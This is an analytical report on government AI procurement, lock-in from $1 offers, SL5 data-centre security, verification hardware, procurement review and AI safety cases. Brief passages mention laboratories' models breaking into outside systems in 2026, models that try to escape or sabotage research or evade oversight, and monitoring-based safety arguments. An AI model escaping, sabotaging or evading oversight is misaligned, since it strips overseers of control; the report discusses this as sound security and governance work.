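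The consultants seem to have mattered as much as the price. Earlier in 2021, Microsoft had offered a free one-year trial of a tool for investigating attacks, but fewer agencies took it up than the company had hoped. One former salesperson said customers often leave free software unused because installing it and retraining staff is so much trouble. Once Microsoft's consultants had done that work, an agency would have had to repeat it to switch suppliers. Anthropic's promise of technical support with its $1 offer could have a similar effect, though on a smaller scale.

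Microsoft said its only goal was to answer an urgent request from the government, that agencies were free to use other suppliers, and that customers kept the upgrades because they worked well. The Defense Department said it had tested products from several companies. ProPublica relied on eight former employees, most of them anonymous, and one of those it named now works for Trellix. Their account is good evidence of what Microsoft's sales staff intended but weaker evidence that agencies stayed against their own interests, because satisfied customers would have renewed too.

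ProPublica has since presented Microsoft's offer as a warning about the $1 AI deals. In both cases, suppliers added the discount to existing contracts, so agencies did not have to hold a new competition. But Microsoft was already the government's main supplier of office software, and its upgrade replaced other companies' products, while OneGov brought in several competing AI suppliers at once. Agencies will probably find it easier to change a chatbot than the security system that protects every computer they own, at least until they connect the chatbot to their records and procedures.

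### What did the government save?

GSA says OneGov's AI agreements had saved about $1.4 billion by September 2026, for about 3.5 million federal employees. By late October it had raised the figure to about $1.6 billion. Agencies paid almost nothing under the first offers, so the saving depends almost entirely on what they would otherwise have paid.

The September figure is equivalent to $400 per employee. At the commercial prices Ask Sage cited, $20 to $35 a month, a year's subscription would cost $240 to $420. GSA's total is therefore consistent with assuming that the government would have bought a full-price subscription for every employee who had access. GSA may have calculated the saving another way, and some employees had access to more than one tool. But if GSA did assume this, the figure greatly overstates the saving, because few agencies would have paid full price for staff who rarely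 or never use AI. One million subscriptions at the same prices would have cost $240 million to $420 million for a year.

Savings from a percentage discount can also mislead because the apparent savings grow as agencies spend more. Anthropic estimates that its new agreement could save the government $1 billion. If that figure represents only the 40% discount, the government would have to use Claude services worth $2.5 billion at full price and pay $1.5 billion for them.

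Better data could show whether the cheap first year made agencies dependent. For each agency, the government would need to publish how many people used each tool during the trial, how much text they processed, what the agency paid for the same work afterwards, and whether other suppliers had a chance to compete. Federal contract records show some of this, such as the FCC's $1 order. They may show less in future, because agencies can now buy ChatGPT through cloud marketplaces, where the cost could be hidden in a larger computing bill.

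From 1 October 2026, agencies paid for every use of ChatGPT, while Gemini still cost 47 cents for the whole agency. If agencies that had both tools moved their routine work to Gemini, a year of nearly free ChatGPT did not lock them in. If they kept paying for ChatGPT, they were either locked in or thought it was worth the extra money. Asking staff to do the same tasks with both tools before Google's price is due to change at the end of February would help to separate those explanations.

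## Why is data-centre security hard to add later?

The Pentagon took seven months to remove Claude from its systems, but changing the building, network and chips an AI system runs on can take years. IAPS argues that security features are simpler and cheaper to build into a data centre than to add after construction, and that some have to be there from the start. Its summary gives no figures for the difference, so the strength of the argument depends on how each feature works.

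Security Level 5 (SL5) is the most demanding of five levels of protection for AI models that RAND, a US research organisation, defined in 2024. A data centre at this level should be able to stop the most capable states from stealing or sabotaging a frontier model. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes such an attack as the equivalent of 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to $1 billion.

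The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group whose contributors include security staff from AI laboratories, wants laboratories to be able by 2028 or 2029 to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. It does not yet ask them to work at that level. The first draft written for the task force, from March 2026, covers only the measures that a laboratory has to plan years ahead.

### Buildings and shielding

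Computers give off radio waves and other emissions that a skilled attacker can use to work out secrets such as encryption keys. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want SL5 equipment to sit in "red zones", rooms built to the rules for US intelligence agencies' secure facilities. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier that blocks radio signals, and special power equipment stops anyone from working out the computers' activity from the electricity supply. Windows are allowed only where safety codes require them. Racks that hold the most sensitive models need a second layer of shielding that weakens signals by 100 decibels, or ten billion times in power.

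Every pipe, duct and cable that enters a secure room is a possible gap in its barrier. AI data centres need a lot of power and cooling, so they have many of these openings. An architect can plan for them in advance, but a later owner has to find and seal each one while working around running equipment. Some security requirements also depend on the site. Guards must reach an alarm within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how secrets are stored in the room, and the outer fences and controlled areas need land.

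Most existing data centres probably don't control emissions well enough. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that current standards rarely recommend enough control, except for classified work. Rebuilding a data centre while it runs can interrupt service and endanger people working near live electrical equipment, according to ACHR News' *Infrastructure Upgrades at Live Data Centers*, which mentions an outage that cost one company $150 million. The alternative is to shut the site down and lose the computing time.

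Shielded racks may be easier to add than shielded walls, if the floor can carry them and the cooling still works. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how strong the rack shielding must be, or whether the most sensitive computers need their own rack, room or building. How much of an existing site a laboratory could keep will depend largely on the answers.

### Isolated networks

The draft calls for two layers of isolation. All SL5 work takes place on a network with no outside connection. Within that network, "weight enclaves" hold the model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy of the model. Each enclave must be in a single building, and a hardware device limits how much data can leave it per second. The weights are far larger than the text a model writes, so the right limit lets answers out but makes stealing the weights impractically slow.

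In a hypothetical example, a data centre holds 2 terabytes of model weights and limits outgoing data to 100 kilobytes a second. A thief would need about 231 days to copy the weights out. At four bytes per token, the limit allows 25,000 tokens a second, enough for 500 AI agents that each write 50 a second. A laboratory that wanted 5,000 agents would have to raise the limit tenfold, which would reduce the thief's time to about 23 days. Thiergart and colleagues do not set a limit, and they acknowledge that the method works only while the weights are much larger than the output.

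A laboratory can unplug a network in minutes, but its researchers then have to work without it. Programmers could no longer write and run code interactively inside an enclave, because all code there must pass tests and be digitally signed before it runs. Data from outside would wait in a separate staging area for screening. A laboratory that has built its tools around open connections would need to rebuild many of them, much as an office that has built its workflows around one model would need to rework them to switch models.

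Training could be even harder to change. Some developers spread a training run across several sites. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) describes how Microsoft has linked data centres with dedicated fibre-optic cables so that they can train a model together. Under the SL5 draft, enclaves in different buildings can't connect directly, and staff must carry large amounts of data between them on encrypted storage devices. Thiergart and colleagues admit that this may make training across sites infeasible. They speculate that some kinds of training could manage with one data exchange a day.

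A laboratory that expects to need SL5 therefore has reason to build one large site instead of several smaller ones. If it builds several, buying security equipment later will not combine them into one site.

### Security features in chips

An ordinary processor controls the AI chips in a server. An attacker who takes over that processor may gain access to the model in the chips' memory. Thiergart and colleagues want each AI chip to protect itself by blocking the processor's access to sensitive memory, encrypting what it sends to other chips, resisting physical tampering and running only code with an approved signature.

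Current chips offer partial protection. Nvidia's Blackwell chips can isolate their memory, but they rely on the server's CPU to do so, and chip makers' security guarantees generally don't cover attackers with physical access to the hardware.

Buyers cannot add these features to finished chips. The manufacturer has to include them before "tapeout", when it sends the final design to the factory. Laboratories therefore need to give chip makers their requirements before then, and write them into purchase contracts. If they wait until they need the features, they can only choose from existing designs.

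A laboratory may be able to get partly round this problem by restricting its chips to a small set of fixed programs that it has checked for leaks, both singly and in combination. It would not need the chip maker's help, but its engineers would have more work to do, and Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether the method can handle everything that laboratories do with their models.

### Staff vetting

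The draft sorts jobs into five levels of sensitivity. Everyone fills in a background form modelled on the one for US security clearances, and interviewers also question people at the top two levels and their referees. Only people at the highest level may enter a red zone without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times. The laboratory repeats the checks every 13 to 18 months.

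A laboratory can't set up staff vetting and monitoring quickly, even if it hires more people. It needs investigators, legal advice and enough approved technicians to keep the site running. Laws in California and Illinois restrict how closely employers can monitor staff, and Thiergart and colleagues have not worked out how to screen foreign nationals to the same standard. They also doubt that private vetting can stop the most capable states at all, and think laboratories may need access to government checks. A laboratory would have to negotiate that access with officials, and it can't control how long they take.

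Vetting also comes too late for people who already know the secrets. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that the designs and methods behind a model are spread across code, documents, conversations and researchers' memories. If a laboratory starts vetting in 2028 and rejects someone it hired in 2025, it can take away their access but not what they have already learned. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing information so that few people know all of it, but this protects only what the laboratory has not yet shared widely.

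### What a six-month switch requires

If a laboratory decided on 1 July 2028 to move to SL5, it would have to finish by the end of that year. Nvidia does not publish its design schedules, but Petrie and Aarne (2025) report in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that, according to some sources, major changes take three years from design to rollout. On that schedule, Nvidia would have had to start work by the end of 2025, before the SL5 draft existed. Thiergart and colleagues list the supply of suitable chips as an open question.

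They do not divide their requirements into work before and after the decision, but the six-month aim suggests a division like this one:

| | Before the decision | In the following six months |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Choose the site, build sealed and shielded rooms, plan routes for pipes and cables | Install the last racks and test the shielding |
| Network | Put the computers that use the weights in one building and adapt the software | Cut outside connections and set the data limits |
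| Chips | Agree security features with the maker and buy chips that have them | Switch the features on and test a sample |
| Staff | Set up vetting and approve enough people for the top level | Withdraw access from everyone else |

Most of the cost probably comes before the decision, so a laboratory that agrees with the six-month aim but doesn't start building is not keeping the option open.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives an even shorter target of three to six months. The institute, which hosts the task force, thinks laboratories on their current course will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5. OpenAI has said it expects to have automated researchers by 2028, and Thiergart and colleagues consider a laboratory close to that point the main user of SL5, so protection that arrived in 2029 could be late. However, the task force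 exists to promote SL5, so its case for urgency needs support from people with less at stake.

### Equipment for checking compliance

A similar problem arises with hardware that could verify compliance with AI rules. If governments agreed to limit the size of training runs, each would want evidence that the others were keeping to the limit. Equipment in data centres could supply some of that evidence, but only if it were already in place.

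Petrie and Aarne propose a small processor that observes what an AI chip is doing and checks it against agreed rules. A secure enclosure around it would show signs of tampering or disable the chip if someone broke in. The processor could be part of the chip itself or a separate device.

Building security into the chip gives the best protection, because an attacker would struggle to alter signals that never leave the silicon. But Petrie and Aarne estimate that chip makers would need one to four years to change all the leading designs. The old chips would remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years after the new ones went on sale. A programme that started in January 2027 would therefore take 3.7 to 7.9 years and finish between late 2030 and late 2034. It would take longer if growth in computing slowed, because laboratories would keep their old chips in service.

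Separate equipment could arrive much sooner. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judge that engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then attach it to existing chips. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe two other kinds of separate device: taps that copy the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use.

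Separate devices let the owner of an existing site keep its chips. The chip maker doesn't need to redesign a product or reveal trade secrets, and rival governments can inspect a simple device more easily than a complex chip. The same device might also work with several makes of chip.

Separate devices are easier to cheat, though, because an attacker may be able to disconnect them or feed them false data. According to Baker and colleagues, the strongest network taps would need redesigned hardware next to the chips, and the sensors would probably need a trusted group of computers to analyse their readings. Nobody has yet built or tested many of these devices, so all the lead times are informed guesses.

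| Method | Estimated time | Use with existing chips | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built into new chips | 1 to 4 years to change designs, 3.7 to 7.9 until old chips are obsolete at the frontier | No | Needs the chip maker's help |
| Separate device | Under 2 years to design and test one version | Yes | Easier to disconnect or deceive |
| New firmware, the code built into a device | Shorter than for new hardware | Yes, if the maker signs it | Relies on the chip's existing security |

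Petrie and Aarne also guess how much extra cost would significantly burden AI developers. They suggest 1 to 2% in normal circumstances, 5% if a regulation required the equipment and 20% if senior leaders strongly supported it. For a €10 billion data centre, that is €100 million to €200 million, €500 million and €2 billion respectively. The percentages describe what developers might tolerate, not what the equipment would cost.

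Designers need to consider security and verification together, because the two can conflict. Nvidia's chips have a mode that protects data from outsiders, but it currently also blocks separate devices from reading the chips' memory directly. Security and verification can also share equipment. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the data that can flow between groups of chips, so that each group can be used to answer questions but not to take part in a large training run elsewhere. An SL5 enclave needs a similar limit to prevent theft. A builder who left room for devices that limit data flow could use them for either purpose.

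Governments could still reach an agreement without the hardware. Inspectors could start counting chips in data centres straight away, and governments could interview staff and protect whistleblowers. But inspections require governments to let foreigners into their most sensitive sites, and many may refuse. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that researchers should develop the hardware before anyone has decided to use it, because chips take so long to reach commercial production.

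### Does early design fix most of the cost?

Engineers often claim that early design fixes 70 to 80% of a product's life-cycle cost. This claim can mean several different things, but if it held for data centres, it would be a strong argument for settling security at the start.

In a hypothetical case, a company expects a data centre to cost €10 billion over ten years. When the architects finish the plans, the company has spent €200 million, but the plans imply another €7.8 billion for the building, power, cooling and chips. If both amounts count as committed, the company has committed 80% of the expected cost by the end of the design stage.

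A company can still change some of its committed costs. Suppose €3 billion of the committed money is for a second set of chips in year five. The company can still buy fewer or different chips, so only €5 billion, half the total, is out of its control. Even that figure may be too high, since the company could sell the site.

The 80% figure also doesn't measure how much a better design would have saved, because any data centre of this size needs chips and electricity. If the best practical design cost €9 billion and the worst €11 billion, the choice of design would affect at most €2 billion. The other €9 billion would come from the decision to build a data centre of that size.

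A single percentage also hides differences between the parts. Laboratories replace chips every few years and can buy better security each time, if they have asked the chip maker for it early enough. Walls and sites last much longer. Software can change at any time, though not always cheaply. Thiergart and colleagues base their argument on how long each measure takes rather than on the 70 to 80% claim, because those times are easier to check and more useful to a buyer deciding what to do first.

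### Reasons not to build everything in

The requirements may change before a laboratory needs them. Thiergart and colleagues call their draft version 0.1 and expect to revise it significantly. It has no measures aimed specifically at AI models that try to escape or sabotage research, although many of its defences against states would also help against such models. In 2026, laboratories' own models broke into outside systems, which suggests that later versions will need such measures.

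Other bodies are also writing rules. In July 2026 the US standards agency, NIST (2026), held a workshop session with talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for level 3 and a framework from NIST's AI centre. Guo and Tomlinson's analysis, which NIST published as a draft that month, covers only the computing environment and leaves buildings, power, cooling, supply chains and staff to later work. Several of these are the hardest to retrofit. In Europe, the standards body ETSI has published security requirements for AI computing platforms, according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*. A company that builds to one standard may find that its government or customers require another.

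The SL5 draft reduces this risk by adding to an established NIST catalogue of security controls. The Foundation for American Innovation likewise advises builders to start from a proven baseline until there is a standard for AI data centres. This helps with ordinary controls such as access rules, but architects can't use it to work out how thick the shielding should be.

Threats also change, so some of today's equipment will end up protecting against methods attackers no longer use. Guo and Tomlinson expect new hardware, software and AI agents to keep opening new routes of attack, and AI helps attackers exploit weaknesses faster. Some defences can't be bought yet at any price. For example, nobody has a reliable way to detect training data that a skilled attacker has poisoned, so a laboratory could meet every building requirement and remain exposed.

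Strict security also slows research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the two highest levels of protection for research secrets to change how a laboratory works, with limits on travel and on whom researchers can talk to. A laboratory that adopted these levels years early would make slower progress, and a less careful competitor might overtake it. But a laboratory could construct a shielded building and run it under ordinary rules until it needed stricter ones. The loss of productivity is therefore mainly a reason not to activate SL5 early, and a weaker reason not to build for it.

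### Build now, prepare or wait

A builder has three broad choices. It can construct the full SL5 site at once. It can prepare for a later upgrade by building the parts that would be hard to change later and leaving room for the rest. Or it can build an ordinary data centre and deal with SL5 if the need arises.

There appears to be no published estimate of what any of these would cost, and Thiergart and colleagues do not price their requirements. The figures below are invented and show only the extra cost of security, in millions of euros.

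| Choice | Extra cost at construction | Cost of a later upgrade | Total if SL5 is needed | Total if it is not | Time to activate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full construction | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | Weeks |
| Provision | 200 | 900 | 1,100 | 200 | Six months |
| No provision | 0 | 1,800 | 1,800 | 0 | Three years |

Full construction is cheapest here if the laboratory is sure to need SL5 and the requirements stay the same. If new rules forced the laboratory to replace a quarter of what it had built, the total cost of full construction would rise to €1,250 million, more than the total for provision. New rules could also make provision more expensive, but provision puts less money at risk before they arrive.

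The last column may matter more than the money. A laboratory that made no provision would have to stop its most sensitive work for three years, continue it without adequate protection, or move to another site. Any of these could cost far more than the €700 million it would have saved by preparing. But a laboratory that never faces a state-level attack saves €200 million by making no provision. How much a laboratory should pay to keep the option of adding security later depends on how likely it thinks such an attack is.

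Planning ahead works best for features that are cheap to include during construction and very expensive to add later. A suitable site, a continuous outer shell, floors that can bear extra weight and empty cable routes seem to fit. Encryption equipment does not, because a laboratory can buy a newer model later and install it without rebuilding. Chips are harder to classify because the maker pays for the design and will want customers who commit to buying. Several laboratories could request the same features together and share that cost.

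A laboratory doesn't have to prepare all its sites. The SL5 draft reserves enclaves for models dangerous or valuable enough to need them and lets weaker models run elsewhere. A laboratory with ten data centres might prepare only one or two. This would cost much less than preparing all ten, but the chosen sites would need to be large enough for its most advanced training runs several years later, and those may grow faster than it expects.

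Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise organisations that might eventually need the highest security levels to plan now for buildings, vetting and supply chains, even if full protection is years away. They also say that parts of that protection may be impossible without government help. Some of the best encryption equipment, for instance, is available only to governments and their contractors. An essay published by the think tank IFP goes further and proposes a national sprint to reach SL5, which could shift some of the cost from laboratories to taxpayers. That shift would be easier to justify if most of the benefit went to national security.

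Trial sites could replace some of the guesswork about costs. The SL5 team is building mock SL5 data centres with frontier laboratories, according to MATS, a research training programme. If the team published what each security feature cost to include, then tried adding the same feature to an ordinary data centre, builders could see which features are expensive to retrofit. The trial would also need to measure how much slower researchers work inside, because the slowdown lasts as long as the site runs at SL5.

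## Can review before purchase bring later costs into view?

A buyer can bring later costs into a decision by scoring bids on life-cycle cost instead of purchase price. This makes bidders estimate later costs, but their estimates may be wrong. The buyer can also give someone outside the project the power to stop a purchase. That reviewer can challenge the estimates, as long as the review comes early enough and the reviewer doesn't answer to the people who want to buy.

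### Scoring bids on life-cycle cost

The European Union's *Directive 2014/24/EU* (2014) lets public buyers count later costs when they compare bids. Article 67, *Contract award criteria*, requires them to choose the "most economically advantageous tender", which they can identify by price or by cost, including life-cycle cost. They can also weigh cost against quality if the tender documents state the weights. The article doesn't require buyers to look beyond the price, although EU countries may ban awards based on price alone.

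Article 68 covers life-cycle costs to the buyer and other users, such as acquisition, energy, maintenance and disposal. These are only examples, so a buyer could probably add monitoring and expected losses from incidents. The buyer must state in the tender documents what data bidders have to supply and how it will calculate the total.

Environmental costs to other people, such as the cost of greenhouse gas emissions, may also count if the buyer can put a verifiable money value on them. The buyer must use objective criteria that don't favour particular bidders, make the method available to everyone interested, and ask only for data that a normally careful bidder can supply with reasonable effort.

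The only harm to outsiders listed in Article 68 is environmental. An agency buying a system to decide benefit claims can count the cost of carbon emissions from its electricity use, but not the losses of people whose claims the system wrongly refuses. The agency would have to treat that risk as a matter of quality.

The UK's Procurement Act 2023 changed the European phrase "most economically advantageous tender" to "most advantageous tender". The change makes it clearer that the cheapest bid need not win, but running costs count only if the buyer includes them in its criteria.

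The scoring rule can change which system wins. The table applies four rules to systems A and B from the earlier example, in which A is cheaper to buy and B is cheaper to run.

| What the buyer compares | A (millions) | B (millions) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | 1.0 | 6.0 | A |
| Life-cycle cost over two years, 5% discount rate | 10.3 | 11.6 | A |
| Life-cycle cost over five years, 5% discount rate | 22.6 | 19.0 | B |
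| Life-cycle cost over five years, 30% discount rate | 13.2 | 13.3 | A |

An official who prefers A can therefore make it win the comparison by choosing a short period or a high discount rate. Publishing the method in advance lets bidders object, but the assumptions may still be wrong.

The rule can have an even larger effect when the buyer scores quality as well as cost. Suppose a buyer awards up to 60 points for cost and 40 for quality. The cheapest bid gets all 60 cost points, and a bid that costs twice as much gets 30. If the buyer scores the purchase price, A gets 60 points and B gets 10, so B loses even with all 40 quality points. If the buyer scores five-year cost instead, B gets 60 and A gets about 50, so A has to beat B by about 10 points on quality to win.

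Adding emissions to the comparison may make little difference. If the buyer needs the system for two years and values a tonne of carbon dioxide at €100, A would have to emit about 6,900 tonnes a year more than B before B became cheaper. This calculation takes the amounts in the table as euros.

### How a bidder can game the estimate

A bidder that expects to be scored on life-cycle cost has a reason to understate its running costs. If A's supplier puts them at 4 million a year instead of 5 million, A's five-year total falls from 22.6 million to 18.3 million and A beats B, but the buyer would still pay 22.6 million. Understating the running costs by 17% would be enough for A to win.

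A supplier may be able to keep its estimate of later costs low without lying, by assuming that the system will use little text per task, that staff will rarely need to correct its answers, or that a price fixed for one year will last for five. According to the rival that protested against them, the one-dollar offers to US agencies included no clear price for later years, so an agency scoring those offers over five years would have had to guess most of the total.

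Buyers can limit this by setting the assumptions themselves, so that every bidder prices the same number of tasks and updates over the same period. *Contract award criteria* also requires EU buyers to ask for information they can verify, and to check it when in doubt.

Some costs depend on the buyer's own staff, so the buyer has to measure them. In a hypothetical trial, staff check 400 answers from each of two systems. Checking takes three minutes per answer for one system and six for the other, which at €40 an hour costs €2 and €4. If staff check 100,000 answers a year, the second system costs an extra €200,000 annually, which neither supplier's price list would show. Staff may check more carefully when they know someone is measuring them, though, and the next model update may change the result.

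### What US reviewers can stop

In April 2025, OMB issued two memoranda that set review rules for federal agencies, M-25-22 for buying AI and M-25-21 for using it. Both appear to remain current, since the OECD's *OMB AI Acquisition Guidance (M-25-22)* (2026) listed the purchasing rules in July and federal auditors were still applying M-25-21 that autumn. Edwards's *White House AI Action Plan* (2026) reports that OMB added requirements for buying language models in December 2025, including information that agencies must request from suppliers.

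Under M-25-22, an agency brings together staff from different fields, possibly including budget, security and privacy, to plan a purchase and list its risks. It must test the systems on offer before choosing one, as far as practicable. OMB also advises agencies to use product demonstrations to look for signs that lock-in will make a system expensive in the long term. Officials review and comment on planned purchases, but OMB does not give them a veto.

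Most of the memorandum's advice on running costs applies after the contract begins. It advises agencies to evaluate a system's value periodically, including operation and maintenance costs, and to consider retiring the system if costs change. An agency can use these checks to avoid renewing a bad purchase, but by then its work may depend on the system.

OMB memo M-25-21 gives agencies a stronger power to stop using AI, but on the basis of risk rather than cost. For high-impact uses, each agency's chief AI officer must set up an independent review before the agency accepts the risk. If a use doesn't meet the minimum safety practices, the agency must stop it safely. Small, short pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer approves them.

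The same officer is responsible for promoting AI, which creates a conflict of interest. The White House described these officers as "change agents and AI advocates" (Engadget, *White House wants federal agencies to maximize the use of 'American AI'*). At the Department of Homeland Security, the chief AI officer can now waive any requirement of the department's own AI policy, including its bans on certain uses, but must document the reasons and cannot override the law or government-wide policy (MeriTalk, *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*). Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objects that the waivers never expire and that the privacy and civil rights offices don't independently review them (quoted in FedScoop, *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*).

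An audit of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) suggests that the duty to stop a system can be weak in practice. Agencies had until April 2026 to adopt the minimum practices, including a documented impact assessment. The inspector general who oversees the IRS examined five high-impact systems, already in use, that help select its work. Two had no documented assessment, and the other three had assessments made under older guidance, according to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026). The IRS agreed to complete its assessments by November, seven months after the deadline.

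The memoranda do not cover some important purchases. M-25-22 does not apply to AI bought for national security systems, so it would not have covered Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks. It applies to contracts whose tenders were issued on or after 30 September 2025, and to extensions of older contracts after that date, so it did not yet cover the one-dollar offers when GSA arranged them in August.

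### Review at fixed points

Large projects change between the first proposal and the start of operation, so some governments review them more than once. The UK runs assurance reviews at set points, or "gates", from the early business case to the finished service. In Norway, outside consultants review the choice of solution for the largest state projects at an early stage, and later the cost estimate, before parliament approves the money.

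A fall in cost overruns after such a scheme begins would not prove that review made projects cheaper. An overrun is the amount by which a project exceeds its approved budget, so a higher budget makes the overrun smaller even if the project costs the same. Suppose a project has a budget of 100 million and costs 120 million, an overrun of 20%. If reviewers persuade parliament to approve 120 million instead, the overrun disappears, but the project costs taxpayers the same amount.

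The review would still have been useful, because parliament would know the likely cost before it decided. To find out whether review also reduced the cost, researchers would need to compare similar projects with and without review over the same years. This is difficult when a government reviews all its largest projects, since the unreviewed ones are smaller. Better estimating methods or changes in construction prices could also explain a difference between earlier and later projects.

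### Canada's Phoenix pay system

Canada's Phoenix pay system, which did not use AI, went ahead after its managers learned that the budget was too small. The government wanted to replace a 40-year-old system that paid 290,000 employees and save about C$70 million a year by centralising and automating the work. The Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) describes what went wrong.

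In 2009, the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that controls spending, approved C$155 million to build and introduce the software. In spring 2012, the contractor, IBM, estimated that it would cost C$274 million, 77% more. Instead of asking for more money, the three executives in charge worked with IBM to fit the project into the old budget by cutting staff, functions and tests. They also reduced the gap between the two launch dates from seven months to two.

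The executives removed or postponed more than 100 important functions. Phoenix could no longer process requests for retroactive pay, for example when an employee had temporarily filled a more senior job. They planned to add the missing functions after all 101 departments and agencies had moved to Phoenix. They did not recalculate the savings they had promised.

The auditors checked 111 of the 984 functions that pay staff needed at launch and found that 30 were missing. Of the other 81, 20% had failed a test, and the department had not retested them. It had never tested the system as a whole. It had planned a trial with one department, but the executives cancelled it in June 2015 because Phoenix had major defects and rescheduling would have delayed the launch.

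Nobody independent of the project had the authority to stop it. The department's internal auditors planned four audits of Phoenix but did none. An outside company, S.i. Systems, reviewed whether Phoenix was ready, but the executives approved its questions and chose whom it could interview. S.i. Systems concluded that Phoenix was ready, despite raising serious concerns about security and contingency plans.

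The consulting firm Gartner gave a clearer warning after the Treasury Board's staff hired it to assess whether departments were ready. On 11 February 2016, it reported that Phoenix might not pay people accurately or on time. It recommended starting with a few departments that had simpler payrolls and running the old system alongside the new one. The executives did not consider this advice before the launch on 24 February. On 18 February, they told the department's most senior official that everything was ready.

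The cuts kept C$119 million out of Phoenix's original budget, but the Auditor General of Canada concluded in 2018 that the system had already cost the government hundreds of millions of dollars and that repairs would take years. By June 2017, outstanding pay errors totalled more than C$520 million, counting both overpayments and underpayments. That total does not measure the government's losses, because the government could recover overpayments and owed underpaid staff their money anyway.

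A full budget might not have prevented all of this. Centralising the pay staff had caused trouble before Phoenix started. The department expected each adviser at the new pay centre to handle 200 employees' files, but by July 2015 each could manage only about 150. Many were new because experienced advisers had not moved to the centre. Some of the later errors and delays may have come from this shortage of skilled staff, and the audit does not separate the cost of those problems from the cost of the missing functions.

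Phoenix had become hard to cancel by the time Gartner reported. Officials argued they lacked the money and pay advisers to keep the old system running. A reviewer who had seen IBM's estimate in 2012, before development began, could have recommended a larger budget or a different system while the old pay offices still existed. The Auditor General recommended compulsory independent reviews at a project's main decision points, with results going directly to senior officials, and the government agreed.

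### Safety cases at AI laboratories

An AI laboratory could use a similar gate before it trains or releases a model. The project team would have to present a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The method comes from safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends it to development, including training, and argues that developers should be able to explain why a system does not pose unacceptable risk.

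A safety case can reveal later costs before purchase because its argument depends on safeguards that somebody has to pay for. Suppose a laboratory argues that an AI agent is safe because software monitors all its actions and staff investigate every serious alarm. A reviewer can ask how much computing and how many staff this requires, and whether the budget covers them. If the laboratory can afford to monitor only half of the agent's actions, the argument fails because it assumes that all of them are monitored.

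Customers could ask for a safety case, which is an argument that a system is safe for a particular use. A hospital that lets a model change prescriptions would need one for that use, and the argument might depend on a pharmacist checking every change. If the hospital later reduced the checks to save money, it would have to reconsider whether the system was safe.

Who judges the case matters as much as its contents. In 2025, the leading laboratories relied mainly on their own staff and boards, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025). OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group evaluated models and reported to its leadership and a board committee. Google DeepMind used internal councils. Anthropic referred high-risk cases to its board and to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was set up to represent the company's public mission.

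Internal reviewers can see confidential code and test results, and they may understand a model better than outsiders. But their employer loses money when they delay a training run. A laboratory could reduce this conflict of interest by letting reviewers choose their own tests and report to the board without going through the team that wants to continue the run. Phoenix's main outside review had neither protection.

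Outside judges would have less reason to approve an unsafe run, unless the laboratory chose and paid them. They could come from a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, but they would need access to secret information and enough expertise to challenge the laboratory's engineers. A government could also give them the legal power to stop a run, which customers don't have.

A checkpoint before training would have to apply earlier than much of the law does. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which responds to new rules in California and the EU, covers models the company has released and some internal uses where a model might evade oversight. When OpenAI (2026) published it in May, it said its older Preparedness Framework remained the basis for managing the most serious risks. That older framework includes internal practices that go beyond the legal requirements.

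A safety case written before training would also rest on less evidence, because nobody can test a model that does not yet exist. Its developers have to predict its abilities from smaller models and earlier versions. A laboratory could approve training only up to a certain point, then require a new case based on tests of the partly trained model. Even then, a well-written case could be wrong, as the failures that pre-release tests missed in 2026 suggest.

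### Is review worth the delay?

When the White House (2025) released the two memoranda, Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" for agencies' slow adoption of AI. The objection is reasonable, because an agency goes without the benefits of a useful system while it waits.

Suppose a review of systems A and B takes three months and uses 200,000 of staff time. If each month without a system costs the agency another 200,000, the review costs 800,000 in total. Choosing B instead of A saves about 3.7 million over five years, so the review is worth its cost if it has at least a 22% chance of changing the choice from A to B. If each month of delay costs 1 million, the chance needs to be almost 90%. This calculation leaves out safety, which could justify a longer review.

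Agencies can save time by starting the review while they plan the purchase, but the Federation of American Scientists found that agencies and suppliers struggle to decide when in a purchase to assess risks. OMB encourages agencies to simplify approval for closely related uses with similar risks, which would spare them from repeating the same work for every office that wants the same tool.

Avoiding formal review can also shift the work to daily operations. The Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal hiring policy, has told agencies that using AI to screen résumés is generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews the records behind the decision. ExecutiveGov's *OPM Urges Federal Agencies to Advance AI Use in Hiring* describes this as part of an effort to expand AI in hiring. An agency that relies on the exemption avoids one-time paperwork but must pay for human review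 of every application. If officials stop reading the records to save time, the agency has neither the formal review nor the daily check.

### What if nobody knows the running cost?

Reviewers may not have reliable figures for AI running costs, because few organisations publish what they spend on checking AI's work. M-25-22 provides for an online collection of purchasing information, open only to executive agencies, which may include the prices they have negotiated for common AI systems. Those prices would help reviewers judge supplier fees. The collection would be more useful if agencies also recorded staff time and retesting costs.

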